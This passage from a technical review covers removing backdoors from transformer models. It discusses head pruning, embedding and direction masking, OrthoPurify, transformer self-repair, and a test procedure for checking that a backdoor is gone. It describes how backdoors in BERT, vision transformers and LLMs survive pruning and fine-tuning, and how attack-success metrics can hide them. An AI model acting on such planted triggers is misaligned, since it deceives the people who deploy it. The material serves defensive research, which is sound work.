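Realignment weakened the backdoor more than any other step, but it also lowered clean accuracy by eight or nine points. Fine-tuning then recovered nearly all of that loss without making the backdoor effective again. Across all five attacks, realignment alone lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by an average of seven points for BERT and about four for Llama2-7B.

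The researchers suggest that the suspicious heads also carry information that the ordinary task needs. That agrees with the damage Lyu and colleagues saw when they switched off hijacked heads in BERT, though they lost about 20 points and didn't retrain the models. The evidence would be stronger if realigning an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy less, but the paper doesn't test this. Fine-tuning can restore most of the clean accuracy that BERT loses. After it, the full method's accuracy on SST-2 was within three points of the undefended model's for all five attacks, and slightly higher for three of them.

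## Removing backdoors from vision transformers without knowing the trigger

Lyu and colleagues, who switched off hijacked heads in 2022, suggested that the method could become a defence for image models. PURE prunes heads in BERT without knowing the trigger, but no defence published since 2022 appears to do the same in vision transformers. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that there are no pruning defences tailored to vision transformers. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a method that prunes suspicious image tokens while a model answers a question, which leaves the heads and the backdoor in place.

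This gap limits any comparison with BERT, because nobody has shown that a defender with only clean images would choose the same heads as Lyu and colleagues, who had the trigger. Other researchers have removed neurons, embedding dimensions or directions in the model's internal space, and their results give indirect evidence about whether heads are a good target.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

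Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed Fine-Pruning in 2018 for convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers before vision transformers. It assumes that some neurons respond to the trigger and little else, so that they stay quiet on clean images. The method has three steps:

1. Run clean images through the model and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the quietest neuron, then the next quietest, until clean accuracy has fallen as far as the defender will accept.
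3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

PURE works much like Fine-Pruning, but it prunes heads instead of neurons and uses the variance of attention instead of activation. In a transformer, Fine-Pruning usually removes units from the feed-forward blocks. The base vision transformer has 3,072 of these units in each of its 12 blocks, or 36,864 in all, compared with 144 heads, so a defender can remove much smaller parts of the model by pruning units. The feed-forward blocks also hold about two thirds of the model's weights, and the heads about one third.

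The method did badly when Yuan, Zhou and colleagues tested it on DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, in *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023). Before pruning, the model classified 72 percent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and every triggered picture as the attacker wanted. When they pruned its fully connected layers, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 85 percent until they had removed 90 percent of the neurons, by which point clean accuracy had dropped sharply. Fine-tuning the model at the best pruning level did not make the defence work.

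This backdoor persisted even after the classifier had lost most of its accuracy. If it had been in neurons that had low activation on clean images, the early removals should have weakened it. The neurons that carry it may also be active on clean images, or much of it may be in the attention layers, which were not pruned.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern in DINO, a transformer that locates objects in images. Fine-Pruning brought the attack success rate below 50 percent only after removing more than 60 percent of the neurons, and by then the detector had become much worse at detecting objects in clean images. The paper attributes the drop to the detector's collapse rather than to removal of the backdoor. Shen, Cai and colleagues report in *DF-LoGiT* (2026) that some backdoors published that year also survived neuron pruning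 up to the point where clean accuracy suffered.

Fine-Pruning sometimes works, but unpredictably. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, applied it to two models that describe pictures in words. They pruned only the adapter, a small network that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR of a patch trigger from 99.4 to 0.6 percent, but the ASR of a pattern blended into the whole picture fell only from 97.9 to 86.9 percent. In Qwen3-VL, the ASR of the patch trigger was still 96.9 percent after Fine-Pruning.

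### The cost of pruning attention layers

Few studies have compared the effects of pruning different parts of a backdoored transformer. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) did so with FT-Transformer, which treats each column of a table as a token. The model sorted patches of forest into seven types of tree cover using measurements such as the slope of the ground. The trigger was an unusual value in a single column.

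They removed feed-forward neurons in order of activation until the backdoor was gone, which meant removing half the neurons. They then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 clean examples.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| After pruning | 70.2 | 1.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 92.1 | 4.2 |

Pruning removed this backdoor specifically. If the pruned model had been guessing on enough inputs to lose 25 points of accuracy, the ASR would have fallen by only about 27 points. But clean accuracy began to fall at once, while the ASR held steady until about 20 percent of the neurons had been pruned. Pleiter and colleagues infer that the backdoor and the clean task may share neurons. They also used the trigger to decide when to stop pruning. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, and one who stopped after losing a few points of accuracy might have left the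 backdoor in place.

When they included the attention layers in the pruning, removing the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by twice as much. They had expected attention to contribute little, because a trigger in one column needs no context from the others. That reasoning is incomplete, because FT-Transformer classifies from a [CLS] token, which the trigger can reach only through an attention head. The doubled loss is not evidence that attention played no part in the backdoor.

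This result does not transfer directly to whole heads in vision transformers. Pleiter and colleagues pruned individual units with low activation in the attention layers, and their model processed table rows, which have far fewer tokens than images. The result does show that which components are pruned can matter as much as how many.

### Embedding dimensions

Fine-Pruning relies on clean data that never activates the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues try to get around this by making stand-ins for the unknown trigger. Their method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns two masks for the same network. One should keep the clean task and remove the backdoor, and its inverse should do the opposite. Each component has a mask value a and a selection value s, both between 0 and 1:

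mask = σ(k(a − ½)) + s · σ(k(½ − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(½ − a)) + s · σ(k(a − ½))

Here σ is an S-shaped function, and a large k pushes its output close to 0 or 1. If s is near 1, both masks keep the component, because the clean task and the backdoor may both need it. If s is near 0, one mask keeps the component and the other removes it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. On clean images, adjust the masks so that the masked model agrees with the original and the inverse-masked model disagrees with it.
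2. Search for changes to the clean images that alter the original model's answer and give the same new answer in the inverse-masked model. That model has lost components needed for the clean task, so the search favours changes that work through the backdoor.
3. Adjust the masks again so that the masked model ignores those changes and still classifies clean images as before.

The method alternates between the last two steps. In convolutional networks, it removes channels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter across the image. With only two clean images per class, IMS left a median ASR of 5.6 percent across many attacks and networks, compared with 29.5 percent for Fine-Pruning. However, it lost a median of 17.3 percent of the original accuracy, compared with 3.2 percent for Fine-Pruning.

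Dunnett and colleagues masked embedding dimensions in each block of a vision transformer. An embedding dimension is one of the 768 entries in a token's vector. They tested this on ViT-B/16, the base model with 16-pixel patches, trained on GTSRB, a dataset with 43 classes of traffic sign. Of the attacks, BadNets adds a visible patch to the picture, BPP slightly reduces the range of colours, and IAB uses a pattern that changes from picture to picture. The table gives median results.

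| Attack | Clean images per class | ASR after | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| BadNets | 100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| BPP | 2 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| BPP | 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| IAB | 2 | 67.4% | 3.1% |
| IAB | 100 | 67.3% | 1.9% |

The last column gives the loss as a percentage of the model's starting accuracy, not in percentage points. A model that started at 98 percent accuracy and lost 2.0 percent of it would end at about 96 percent.

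These are the best results for pruning vision transformers without the trigger, and the defender needs only 86 clean images at the lowest setting. The pruned models also classified most pictures with the BadNets and BPP triggers correctly again. The method clearly failed on IAB, and using fifty times as many clean images made no difference. The search for stand-in triggers may not have found anything resembling IAB's trigger, which varies between pictures.

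Dunnett and colleagues rightly call the experiment preliminary. It covers one dataset and three attacks, and it does not compare IMS with other defences on the same vision transformers. They do not settle which part of a transformer is best to prune, but they suggest the query, key and value matrices as candidates. Pruning those would bring the method closer to pruning heads.

### One direction for the trigger

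A transformer has no particular reason to store a concept in a single entry of its vectors. It can just as well spread the concept over hundreds of entries in fixed proportions, which makes it a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a direction that represents the trigger. They took pairs of pictures that were identical except for the trigger and averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors:

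r = (1/n) Σ (x_triggered − x_clean)

Here n is the number of pairs and x is the vector at a chosen layer. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each image and keeps what the trigger adds to all of them.

To test whether this direction affects the answer, they added r to the vectors of clean pictures. Across 33 models, this moved 93.7 percent of the pictures to the attacker's class. Subtracting r from the vectors of triggered pictures returned 53.8 percent of those pictures to the correct class. When they changed only the [CLS] vector, these figures fell to 67.6 and 21.3 percent.

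They then removed the direction from the weights. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Suppose a layer's output has two dimensions and equals (1, 2), and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The output's component along r̂ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along r̂. The edit permanently builds this subtraction into the patch embedding and the output matrices of every attention step and feed-forward block. If r̂ lay along a single axis, the formula would set one row of each matrix to zero, which is the same as pruning one embedding dimension.

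On average, the edit lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The table shows results for the models trained on CIFAR-100 with triggers in 5 percent of the training images.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Target-class pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 78.7 to 0.0 | 81.5 to 81.8 | 91 to 70 |
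| TrojanNN | fixed pattern in one area | 99.7 to 0.0 | 83.1 to 81.6 | 90 to 0 |
| Blended | second picture mixed into the whole image | 99.5 to 53.9 | 82.5 to 81.9 | 92 to 81 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 75.8 to 0.0 | 71.4 to 70.9 | 75 to 14 |
| SSBA | faint pattern that varies by picture | 98.0 to 0.1 | 82.3 to 82.8 | 89 to 74 |
| BPP | reduced range of colours | 98.2 to 0.0 | 71.9 to 71.7 | 73 to 38 |

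The edit failed only on the Blended attack with CIFAR-100. Blended's trigger covers the whole picture, so the model has to detect different features in different patches, and a single direction may not capture all of them. That cannot be the full explanation, because the edit worked on Blended models trained on CIFAR-10.

The last column gives a reason to read the other rows with caution. Karayalçin and colleagues report precision and recall without naming the class, but the numbers fit only a single class, presumably the attacker's target. After the edit, the TrojanNN model recognised no clean pictures of that class, and the WaNet model recognised only 14 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed because one class in 100 accounts for only 1 percent of the pictures. A model that never predicts the target class also has an ASR of zero whether or not the backdoor is still there, so that score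 is little evidence that the backdoor was removed.

This probably happens because r contains everything the trigger changes, including evidence for the target class, so removing r can also remove what the model uses to recognise that class in ordinary pictures. A fall in recognition from 90 percent to zero is too large to be a correction, but a small fall may be one, because some of the backdoored models had been predicting the target class too often.

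The damage was smaller on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With triggers in 10 percent of the training pictures, the edit reduced recognition of the target class from 92 to 88 percent for TrojanNN, from 94 to 90 for SSBA and from 94 to 70 for WaNet. It reduced the ASR to below 1 percent for all three attacks.

None of this is a defence yet, because making the pairs of pictures requires knowing the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge this and present the direction as a tool for studying backdoors.

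### Finding the direction from clean data

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can try to reconstruct it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) presents a method that edits a model's weights to remove a backdoor. With the real trigger, the method removed 99 percent of the backdoor and kept 96 percent of clean accuracy. With a reverse-engineered trigger, it still kept over 90 percent of clean accuracy. Its success then depends on the quality of the reconstruction, which may be hardest to ensure for triggers that vary between images.

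Karayalçin and colleagues tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. They measured how strongly the early layers' output matrices line up with the classifier's direction for each class, and flagged a model if one class stood out. This takes about a minute and needs no images. The method easily detected WaNet and BPP, was often borderline for SSBA and failed for patch triggers. It identifies only the target class, so a defender would still have to find the direction to remove.

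Yang and colleagues get further by comparing the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. Their method, OrthoPurify, works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect weights to get the change ΔW that fine-tuning made.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original for a few steps on clean examples and compute its change in the same way.
3. Find the ten main directions of each change and measure the angles between the two sets.
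4. Treat any direction in the suspect change that is more than 50 degrees from the clean set as hijacked, and collect these directions as the columns of a matrix D.
5. Replace the suspect weights W with W − ΔW D Dᵀ.

Ordinary fine-tuning would have produced the same direction if the angle is near zero, but not if it is near 90 degrees. In LLaVA's adapter, most directions were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, while one was consistently more than 70 degrees away. The method needed only 64 clean examples and eight training steps, because the main directions of a change settle almost immediately.

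The ASR fell to zero in all 24 of the main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. In those tests the method edited adapters, but Yang and colleagues also tried it on vision transformers. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, used as an ImageNet classifier, the ASR fell from 95.29 percent to zero with no loss of accuracy. With BadVision, the attack on LLaVA's image encoder, it fell from 96.88 to 6.84 percent, about four points above the false-alarm rate of 2.73 percent on clean inputs. LLaVA's captions for clean pictures were no worse after the edit.

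These results are stronger than any that pruning has achieved in vision transformers without knowledge of the trigger, but OrthoPurify requires clean weights from before the suspect fine-tuning, which PURE's user does not have. If the backdoor was already in those weights, it would not appear in ΔW, and the method would not remove it.

Removing the hijacked directions, a small part of the change, was enough to break the backdoor. Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only those directions and discarding the rest of the change. The ASR was low, so the backdoor also needs weights that serve the ordinary task.

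### Whether heads are the right unit

Which parts of the model a backdoor affects seems to depend on the trigger. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits CLIP's representation of a picture into the contributions of individual heads and feed-forward blocks. It reports that patch triggers mainly affected the heads, especially in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole picture mainly affected the feed-forward blocks. Pruning only heads would therefore miss much of a whole-picture trigger's effect.

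Head pruning is better suited to patch triggers. The results of Karayalçin and colleagues also link these triggers to the last layers. In DeiT-S, another small vision transformer, changing the [CLS] vector had an effect only in the last few layers for BadNets, but from about the middle of the network for WaNet. Lyu and colleagues also found most hijacked heads in the deeper layers. All their image triggers were small marks in a fixed place, so their success in vision transformers may not extend to triggers like WaNet or Blended.

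Huang and colleagues found that a trigger can capture nearly all the heads in a layer, so even with a patch trigger, a defender may find no small set of heads to remove. Removing every affected head could eliminate the layer's attention, and removing only the most affected ones would leave others to carry the signal.

Removing a direction avoids this problem. If twenty heads write the trigger's signal along the same direction, one edit stops all twenty, including any that the defender has not identified, and each head keeps the rest of its output. Removing one head deletes everything it contributes and leaves the other nineteen writing the signal. Removing the direction also covers the feed-forward blocks, which head pruning cannot reach, but the target class may depend on the same direction.

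On this evidence, heads are probably the wrong unit to remove for whole-picture triggers, and removing them is unproven for patch triggers. Researchers could settle the question for patches with the public backdoored models that Karayalçin and colleagues used. They would remove hijacked heads from some copies and the trigger's direction from others, then compare the ASR at equal clean accuracy. They should also report how well each edited model recognises the target class, because a model can lose that ability with little change in its overall accuracy.

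## When the backdoor is redundant too, and how to test that it is gone

Duplicate heads or self-repair can let a transformer keep its accuracy after it loses some heads, and they may let it keep its backdoor too. This makes the result of pruning hard to predict, so a defender needs a good test afterwards, and the attack success rate (ASR) alone is a poor one.

### How transformers compensate for missing heads

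When GPT-2 small has to name the right person, eight backup heads take over if the three main heads are missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first reported this and suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual statements to complete and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score of the predicted word, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls once later layers have reacted to the change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although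 one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

In the middle layers, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading word's score and now lowered it less. Some attention heads do the same. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally lower the chosen name's score accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair in GPT-2's name task. This kind of compensation doesn't require a spare copy of the missing head. It could support an attacker's output as well as a correct one, because removing part of what raises an answer's score also weakens what lowers it.

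Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct word's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. A model could make up for a missing head on one word but not on another, and it sometimes did better without the head.

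Part of the self-repair came from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation then scales up what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough. They also suggest that self-repair may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove so many heads.

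Some compensation may reflect the way layers normally interact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The size of this correction depends on the previous layer's output, so weakening a layer also weakens the correction that follows. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but still has backup heads, so the pattern can't be the only source of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues also cite work on vision transformers in which layers reinforced each other instead. Compensation may therefore differ between vision and language models, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

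The closest evidence for BERT comes from a classifier of similar design, a 12-layer DeBERTa model that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to manipulate a language model. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) removed the six heads that contributed most to its decisions. In the worst case, the model missed 273 more attacks out of about 10,000, and its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by 0.015. The researchers suspect compensation and redundancy but did not test for either.

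### What self-repair predicts for hijacked heads

Suppose a trigger adds 6 points to the attacker's class through several heads, while the ordinary words of a review add 2 points to the correct class. Removing heads that supply 5 of the 6 points should defeat the attack, because the trigger then adds only 1 point. But if the rest of the model restores 70 percent of those 5 points, the trigger adds 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 points, and the attack still succeeds.

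Pruning the first hijacked heads may therefore hardly change the attack success rate, which may then drop suddenly once their backups are pruned too. In GPT-2's name task, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Self-repair also varies between inputs, so the trigger may stop working on some texts but not others.

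In a classifier, compensation through the last normalisation is less of a threat than compensation by other heads or feed-forward blocks, which can change the label. The normalisation multiplies all class scores by about the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but usually not which class scores highest.

These predictions are untested, because the experiments on self-repair all concern ordinary abilities. Some backdoors survive pruning, including LWP backdoors in BERT and several in image models. That doesn't establish self-repair, since the parts that survived may have been active all along.

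Researchers who know the trigger could tell the difference with Gong and colleagues' method, by removing the hijacked heads and checking which others become much more important. In GPT-2, the method distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score computed from the intact model had an AUC of 0.67.

To confirm that such heads sustain the attack, researchers could remove the hijacked heads while holding the suspected backups at their original outputs. If the ASR falls further than it did when only the hijacked heads were removed, self-repair had been sustaining the backdoor. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight backups in the name task, the preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57, from about 2.3.

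### How concentrated backdoors are in generative models

*Backdoor Collapse* found single-head drops in attack success rate of 38 to 60 percent in the critical layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggest a concentrated backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) found that the largest effect of any one head was only 3 percent in a small GPT-2 that reasons through hidden vectors instead of written steps.

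The range for Qwen covers three triggers, two of which the researchers added themselves. For the original trigger, the phrase "Current year 2024", the fall was between 39.8 and 43.2 percent, whichever head they disabled. Such similar falls are odd, because Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer, and if each carried a separate 40 percent of the backdoor, the total would exceed 1,100 percent. Either the backdoor needs nearly all the heads in the layer at once, or disabling any one of them disrupts the whole layer. The triggered behaviour was to start the answer with "Aha", which a small disturbance might easily prevent. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for the models with a disabled head, so general damage remains possible.

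In a second model, whose backdoor came from training on human feedback, disabling one head lowered the attack success rate by an average of 97 percent if the head was in layer 5 or 11, and by 19 to 28 percent if it was in layer 4, 6 or 7. This shows that the backdoor was concentrated in certain layers, but not in a few heads within them.

Parekh's table shows what happened as more heads were removed from the GPT-2 model, whose task had true-or-false answers.

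| Heads removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 98 | 97 |
| 3 | 92 | 92 |
| 5 | 91 | 91 |
| 8 | 79 | 73 |
| 10 | 70 | 63 |

Clean accuracy fell by 29 points and ASR by 37. If the loss in clean accuracy came from random guessing, guessing alone would also have lowered ASR by about 30 points. Removing these heads therefore did little that was specific to the backdoor. The test used only 100 inputs, so the 3 percent effect amounts to three inputs.

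The figures for Qwen and GPT-2 are not directly comparable, because the experiments differed in several ways:

- The Qwen experiment only evened out a head's attention, while the GPT-2 experiment ablated the head.
- The Qwen figures cover only heads in layers already known to be critical. The GPT-2 figure is the maximum for the whole model.
- One attack succeeded by adding a word to the answer, the other by reversing a true-or-false judgement.
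- The GPT-2 model runs several hidden reasoning steps before it answers, which gives the trigger's signal more routes to the output.

Parekh contrasts the 0.03 with an effect of 0.90 for backdoors in ordinary language models, citing *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). That comparison is doubtful too, because the effect comes from a group of heads, not a single one. A later version of the paper, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, reports that ablating about 3 percent of all heads together reduces the attack success rate by over 90 percent.

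The score that Yu and colleagues use to rank heads has also been defined in two ways. *SafeSeek* (2026) defines it as the average effect that ablating a head has on the attacker's output. A later replication instead took a head's average output on triggered inputs, inserted it into a run on a clean input, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. If other heads supply the same signal, a head can score high on this second test even though removing it changes nothing.

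The results fit that description for one of their backdoors, which made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse every request that contained the trigger. Switching off the top-ranked head left the ASR at 100 percent in both models. With 32 heads off (about 4 percent of Qwen's and 3 percent of Llama's), the ASR was still 90.6 percent in Qwen and 69.5 percent in Llama. The reduction of over 90 percent must therefore come from other backdoors or settings.

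A backdoor may also depend mainly on parts of the model other than attention heads. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that the feed-forward blocks in early layers mattered most, in combination with the initial word vectors. Whether a backdoor is concentrated in heads therefore seems to vary, so a defender can't assume that it is.

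### When a lower ASR is not a repair

The replication tested the refusal backdoor on 256 requests that had not appeared in training. An answer counted toward the attack success rate (ASR) only if it contained the attacker's exact refusal, which began "I am sorry".

| Heads switched off | ASR, Qwen2.5 | ASR, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 82.8 | 98.8 |
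| 16 | 84.8 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 74.2 | 65.2 |

By this measure, switching off 32 heads stopped about a third of the attacks on Llama-2. But 58 of the 256 answers now began with a variant such as "We are sorry", which the ASR did not count as successful attacks. When a language model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, about 99 percent were still refusals, so the backdoor had barely weakened.

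In Qwen2.5, some of the improvement was real. Switching off more heads produced more good answers to triggered requests, but also more wrong ones. The model also became worse at ordinary requests and began to refuse harmless ones. This damage started when two heads were off, whereas the attack success rate did not fall noticeably until four were off, so switching off heads never weakened the backdoor without also harming normal use.

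The replication also tried subtracting a "backdoor vector", built from the outputs of the top-ranked heads, from one layer. To judge the result, it used a measure based on good answers:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers to triggered requests) / (share expected without the trigger)

After the subtraction, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.5 percent of triggered requests, compared with an expected 65.6 percent, so the behavioural ASR was 1 − 30.5/65.6 = 54 percent, even though the ordinary ASR had fallen by 95 percent. In Qwen2.5, the ordinary ASR fell by 75 percent and the behavioural ASR by only 28 percent.

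The choice of measure also changed which intervention looked best. For Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 scored best on the ordinary ASR, but 69.5 percent of the resulting answers were the same refusal, slightly reworded. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

These results cover two models and one kind of backdoor, and refusals are unusually easy to reword. The language model classified answers fairly reliably, with 95.4 percent accuracy on 280 that the replicator also checked by hand. More generally, an ASR measures only what its definition covers. For its human-feedback backdoors, *Backdoor Collapse* counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". By that rule, meaningless text would count as a successful attack, and a model that refused everything would appear perfectly repaired.

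A two-class classifier can't reword its answer, but its ASR can still fall because the model guesses or never predicts the attacker's class.

### Whether a backdoor comes back

A company that receives a repaired model may fine-tune it again for its own purposes, which could strengthen what remains of a backdoor even if the new data contain no triggers. If the surviving heads are used for both the clean task and the backdoor, training them to recover clean accuracy may also strengthen the trigger's effect on the output.

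There is little evidence on whether later fine-tuning restores a backdoor that has been removed. When researchers fine-tuned a pruned model for tabular data, its attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 1.7 to 4.2 percent. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuning after realignment left the ASR of HiddenKiller almost unchanged and lowered that of BadNets. In both cases, the fine-tuning was part of the defence, but a later user might train for longer, on another task or with other settings.

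Much more evidence shows that backdoors can survive fine-tuning when nobody has removed them. In *Backdoor Collapse*, fine-tuning on clean data left an average ASR of 41 percent in Mistral-7B and about 90 percent in each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Parekh's backdoor still had an ASR of at least 99 percent after 25 passes through 9,000 clean examples at ordinary learning rates. At a higher rate, the ASR ended at 0, 33 or 69 percent, depending on another training setting. These results are about whether backdoors persist, not whether they return after removal, but they show that the outcome of one round of fine-tuning may not predict the outcome of another.

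Further training can also move a backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that after its own triggers were trained into the compromised Qwen model, the layer on which the original trigger most depended shifted from 18 to 4. Ordinary fine-tuning may have a smaller effect, but a list of hijacked heads made before training could be out of date afterwards.

### A test procedure

The full procedure is for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and so know its trigger. Someone who has a suspect model but doesn't know the trigger can measure only the model's performance on clean inputs.

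1. Give a never-poisoned model the same treatment. Start from the same weights, train on the same data without triggers, then prune and retrain in the same way. Altered text causes some errors by itself, and pruning can add to them, so only the excess over this model is evidence of a surviving backdoor. The control in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, for example, was a model that had received a clean fine-tune.

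2. Remove random heads as a comparison, taking the same number from each layer. Without this, nobody can tell whether the method found the backdoor or merely damaged layers that matter. Use many random sets. If the chosen heads lower the ASR more than all of 19 random sets do, the probability of that happening by luck is one in 20. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control that also matched the damage done. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal affected the model most like that of the real set. Removing these did not expose the backups, which shows that the original result depended on which heads were missing.

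3. Repeat everything with several random seeds, including the poisoning, and report the result of each run. The effect of PURE's pruning step varied widely from run to run, which an average hides. Use enough test inputs as well. An effect seen in three of 100 inputs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent.

4. Test different kinds of trigger, including single words, longer passages, sentence structures and writing styles for text, and both small patches and whole-picture patterns for images. A defence can work on one and fail on another. In *Backdoor Collapse*, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on clean data left an ASR of 1.6 percent for a single word, 22.8 percent for a phrase and 100 percent for a paragraph.

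5. Examine the actual output on triggered inputs. For a text generator, count how many answers are good, wrong or refused, and check a sample by hand. For a classifier, record which class the model chooses and with what probability, because a lower ASR may mean that it now gives a different wrong answer.

6. Measure clean performance on more than one benchmark. Sentiment classification tolerates pruning unusually well, so include a more fragile task such as judging grammar. Report accuracy for each class, since losing the attacker's class entirely may hardly affect the average. For a generator, include ordinary requests and count needless refusals. The heads that carry a trigger can also do ordinary work, as Lasnier and colleagues found for language-switching backdoors, and a single benchmark may not require that work.

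7. Fine-tune the repaired model again on clean data, then repeat the tests with the trigger. Try more than one learning rate and a second task, because a later user may choose either. Fine-tune the never-poisoned model in the same way, so that any rise in errors from the new training does not look like the backdoor's return.
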